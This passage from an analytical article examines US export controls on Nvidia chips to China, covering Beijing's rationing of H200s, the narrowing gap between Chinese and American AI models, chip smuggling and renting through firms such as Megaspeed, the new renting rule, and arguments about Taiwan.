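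Reports conflict on how many H200s Beijing approved. Wang and Delach write that in early 2026 it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance alone. In July the technology publication The Information reported that total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. Beijing may have lowered the number in between, or one of the reports may be wrong.

The Hong Kong figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 a chip, roughly a tenth of what H200s cost on China's unofficial market a year earlier. So either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or the sources overstated the stockpile.

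According to Wang and Delach, supporters of buying argue that Chinese companies have the engineers and the customers but lack computing power. Without better chips, they train models more slowly and can offer them to fewer people. Opponents mainly worry that Washington could cut off supply again, as it did in April 2025 to companies that had built their systems around the H20. They also argue that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies need sales and feedback to improve.

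Some opponents also object to CUDA. In July 2025, *People's Daily* published an interview warning that Nvidia uses its software to lock in customers and arguing that China must build its own software. Thompson wanted to sell chips to China partly because of this lock-in, and Lutnick advertised it on television. Once Chinese officials see the lock-in as a trap, they have a reason to keep the chips out.

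Beijing responded by rationing Nvidia's H200 chips. The Information reported that officials wanted companies to use H200s for training models and favour Chinese processors for running them. Beijing also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

The companies themselves still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a less powerful chip for professional workstations that complies with the export rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders passed six million, but one source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027.

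Those orders probably overstate real demand. Nvidia reportedly told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, which gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. At that rate the three companies would receive at most about 300,000 cards, worth some $3.4 billion. Still, Kwon (2026) points out in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Chinese buyers had avoided a similar Nvidia card in 2025 because they thought it too expensive. Kwon also reports that they want the new one mainly for running models, work that Beijing was trying to move to Chinese chips.

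So far, Bishop's argument has held up better than Thompson's. He predicted that the party's wishes would override the companies' preferences, and 600,000 chips stuck in Hong Kong are strong evidence for that. Thompson could fairly reply that nobody has tried his plan, since Washington never offered Nvidia's best chips or let Huawei return to TSMC.

To settle the dispute, Beijing would have to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips freely for a year or two, so that outsiders could see whether developers stayed with CUDA or kept moving to Huawei, but it is unlikely to do that. A more practical test is to look at which chips Chinese companies use to train and run their new models, if they disclose it.

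### The gap in AI

By the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compared scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American model with downloadable weights about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

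Both comparisons cover only publicly available models, so they leave out stronger models that American companies have built but not released. They also measure model quality, not how many copies a country can run. Supporters of the controls care a great deal about the number of copies, because a country that can run ten times as many AI agents as another is stronger even if their models are equally good.

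China could be within three months for several reasons that have little to do with how many chips it can buy, so the small gap does not necessarily mean that the controls have failed.

One explanation for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's maker Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.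 A company that learns from a rival's model needs less computing power to catch up, but it can't easily overtake the rival that way.

Better algorithms also help developers who are behind. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with half its rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in under five months, provided it learned the same methods. Some of those methods come from Chinese researchers, and DeepSeek's are the best known.

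Training one good model may also take fewer chips than people assume. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ten thousand H200s, about the number several Chinese companies reportedly received, could perform 10^26 operations in roughly ten months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

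If a Chinese company trained its model on Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia, its success would show that the controls had a gap, not that Chinese developers can do without the chips.

The prices Chinese companies pay are better evidence that they are short of computing power. One of the people Reuters interviewed for the Hong Kong report said that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. US rules are only part of the cause, because by autumn Beijing was itself keeping out a very large number of chips that Washington had been willing to license.

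Huawei has not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Both figures are forecasts, and such estimates are easy to misread because some analysts count the two pieces of silicon in each 910C separately. But if the 2026 plan was about right, there were as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong as 910Cs Huawei would make in a year, and each H200 is more powerful.

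Beijing is spending heavily to raise chip production, with subsidies that Wang and Delach put at up to $70 billion. Alibaba has introduced its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E. Kwon attributes China's slow progress to its limited access to advanced manufacturing equipment. This supports Thompson's proposal to tighten controls on chipmaking machines, the half of his plan that Bishop's objections hardly address.

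The controls have probably limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than how good those models are. The companies can train models nearly as good as the American ones, but they struggle to get enough chips to run them for everyone who wants to use them. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls, so the size of the effect will stay uncertain. The new limits on renting chips provide a partial test. If Washington enforces them and the gap between American and Chinese models widens during 2027, rented chips were probably a major reason the gap had stayed small. If the gap doesn't change, distillation and better algorithms become the likelier explanations, unless American companies also find a way to stop distillation in the same period.

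### Smuggling, renting and Megaspeed

Chinese companies can get Nvidia chips without a licence by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Nvidia can't legally sell its Blackwell data-centre chips to Chinese buyers, yet Reuters' source said that sellers in mainland China were offering servers built with them for more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million.

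Renting was easier because the chips never had to enter China, but the two routes can overlap. A company that says it buys chips to rent out abroad might secretly send some to China. US investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company in Thompson's account of Huang's downfall, did this.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after it noticed what it called suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Department of Justice later took the lead in a criminal investigation. In its November statement, the department announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct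 "that may have occurred".

Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating the company and six other people.

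The allegation that she spied for China is separate, and nobody has proved it. Two sources told Reuters that the evidence pointed to someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the espionage claims that other outlets reported, and Beijing rejects them.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after investigators asked for its records. That timing fits Thompson's complaint that Nvidia did only what the law required, but it doesn't show that Nvidia knew of any smuggling or that any took place.

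The rule on renting took effect on November 19, 2026, a week after Huang resigned. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is odd because writing export controls is BIS's job. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

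BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't avoid it just by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule also covers later changes of use, such as when an operator buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese customer. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

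A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, since the chips have to exchange results constantly, but could work well for running one. The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and a shell company can hide that. BIS is taking public comments until January 19 and could still change the threshold.

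Several things over the next year would show how well enforcement works. The Megaspeed investigation could establish whether a large buyer diverted chips without Nvidia noticing, and Nvidia's internal review could establish how carefully it checked. Licence applications from data centres in South-East Asia would indicate how much computing power Chinese companies had been renting. Unofficial chip prices are useful too, but demand affects them as much as enforcement does.

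### Taiwan

Thompson's main argument for selling chips to China, that China is less likely to attack Taiwan while it needs TSMC's chips, is also the hardest to test. China has not attacked in the four years since the controls began, but this is weak evidence against his argument, because an attack was unlikely in any given year with or without the controls.

The H200 provides some indirect evidence against Thompson's belief that sales can restore the deterrent. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so when Washington approved the sales, it offered China a new supply of Taiwanese-made chips. If Beijing valued that supply enough for it to affect a decision about war, it would probably have accepted the offer. Instead, it let in a small share and left the rest in Hong Kong. But Beijing may have refused only because it expected Washington to cut off the supply again, and a supply that China trusted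 might have more influence on its leaders.

The refusal is also consistent with Thompson's warning that China has already learned to manage without TSMC because of the controls. If he is right, selling chips now may be too late to repair the damage.

By March 2026, three months after Trump approved H200 sales to China, US intelligence agencies had softened their assessment of the threat to Taiwan. The approval probably does not explain the change. Deliveries seem to have begun only around July, so China had gained almost no chips from it by March.

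Supporters of the controls claim that China's armed forces would be more dangerous with better AI, and BIS gave military use as a reason for the rules in 2022. The claim is plausible, but like Thompson's argument, it explains how chips could affect the risk of war without showing how much they have affected any decision in Beijing.

Records of what China's leaders say to one another about Taiwan and TSMC would come closest to settling the question, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. Chinese military writing might show whether planners want to capture TSMC's factories intact, destroy them or ignore them. Thompson's theory implies that Beijing should become more willing to take risks over Taiwan as Huawei's production grows. Researchers could look for that pattern over several years, but China's military is also growing stronger, so the two effects would be hard to separate.
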